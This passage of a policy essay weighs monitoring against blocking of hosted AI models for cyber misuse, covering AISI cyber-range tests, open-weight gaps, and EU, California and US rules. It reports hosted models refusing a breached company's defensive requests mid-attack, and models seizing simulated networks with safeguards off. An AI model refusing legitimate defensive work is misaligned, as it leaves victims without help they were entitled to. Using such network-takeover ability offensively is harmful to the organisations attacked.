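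Hosted models have improved in the few months since July. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in AISI's July network test, failed every time. To update its estimate of the gap between hosted and open-weight models, AISI would have to see how long an open-weight model takes to match this result.

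That test had limits too. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Whether monitoring hosted models is still worthwhile

If attackers can get similar help elsewhere within months, monitoring may mainly burden honest customers. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said in June that US adversaries would have the technology "in months" whatever the US did. He put China three to six months behind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that intelligence agencies from the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning that month.

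OpenAI agrees that the lead is short. In August it described rival open-weight models as only a few months behind on cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* goes further and says that agents can already run long cyber operations using open-weight models. OpenAI sells defensive tools, so it benefits if customers feel this urgency, but AISI's tests also suggest that the lead is short.

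Defenders also have reasons to prefer open-weight models, because they can keep their data private and no provider or government can switch the model off. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June worried foreign governments that rely on American AI, according to the interview *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). In it, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but was not as far ahead as people assumed.

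There is still a good case for monitoring. Even if open-weight models stay only four months behind the newest hosted models, attackers who can't use the hosted ones have to work with older capabilities, and this remains true as both improve. The delay helps most when defenders use it to fix flaws.

Attackers also keep using hosted models. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in one year, even though anyone could download an open-weight model. Some of the users may not have known how to run one, and others presumably wanted a better model than the ones they could download. Monitoring gave Anthropic a chance to stop them and learn their methods, an opportunity the developer of a downloaded model would not have had.

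Long attacks give the provider more time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's new network took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker using the hosted model would have to keep sending requests to OpenAI throughout, so even if a monitor took an hour to raise an alarm, OpenAI could still stop most of the attack. A price that low would deter very few criminals.

Open-weight models weaken the case for blocking more than the case for monitoring. Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by the Yale law students Dagher and Xiao, describes an attack on OpenCode, which makes a coding tool. Hosted models helped the company at first, then began refusing its requests. OpenCode had already applied for OpenAI's access programme, and OpenAI happened to approve the application during the attack.

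Dagher and Xiao want the government to help victims of cyberattacks get monitored access to models without guardrails for a limited time, such as 72 hours. This is sensible because blocking requests would delay victims during an emergency, while monitoring for abuse need not stop their work. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could help verify victims, since nearly 7,800 critical infrastructure organisations already use its free scanning service.

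Providers should therefore review their blocks every few months. When open-weight models can do a task reliably, blocking it on a hosted model protects fewer people and still delays defenders. Monitoring can remain useful for longer, though some customers will move to open-weight models to keep their work confidential.

### Legal duties and OpenAI's proposal

Existing law requires little of this monitoring directly. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that come from the models' use. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. The article does not require them to store prompts or run classifiers. It covers open-weight models too, but their developers can report only the incidents they learn about.

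Once it takes effect, Article 72 will go further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform after release. It would not normally cover a general security assistant, because the Act defines high-risk systems mainly by uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them, but does not require them to search customers' requests for such incidents. This gives companies an incentive to look less carefully, because they will then have fewer incidents to report.

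The US government's main step in 2026 was Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, in which it asks developers for up to 30 days of access to models before their release. The Cipher Brief describes this access as voluntary, which fits better with the order's rejection of a formal approval process than Broadband Breakfast's description of it as a requirement.

On 21 October, OpenAI proposed broader duties in a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control:

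- developers of the most advanced models;
- inference providers, which host and run models;
- deployers, which offer models or AI applications to end users;
- the users themselves.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, because no single party could do all of the work. In the testing-firm example, the developer would protect the model's parameters, a cloud platform its servers, and the firm its accounts and the client's data. The hospital would have to repair its own server.

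But securing a system is different from checking how customers use it. A cloud platform could keep every intruder out of its servers and still fail to notice a paying customer attacking a bank. Any law based on the proposal should state which company must look for misuse and what it must tell the others. Otherwise, Amazon and the developer might each assume that the other was looking.

Including inference providers matters most for open-weight models, because it would let governments regulate the companies that rent out these models even though the original developer can't see the traffic. Many of the largest hosts, including AWS, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, have signed OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, but signing creates no legal duty to monitor anyone.

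OpenAI would also gain from such rules, because they would raise costs for competitors that host open-weight models cheaply. That is a reason to examine the details closely, especially the burden on small hosts, but the gap in oversight still exists.

The duties would be hardest to enforce against someone who runs an open-weight model at home. He is the host, the deployer and the user, so no company has a record of what he asked the model to do. A government can still punish him if it catches him attacking a hospital.
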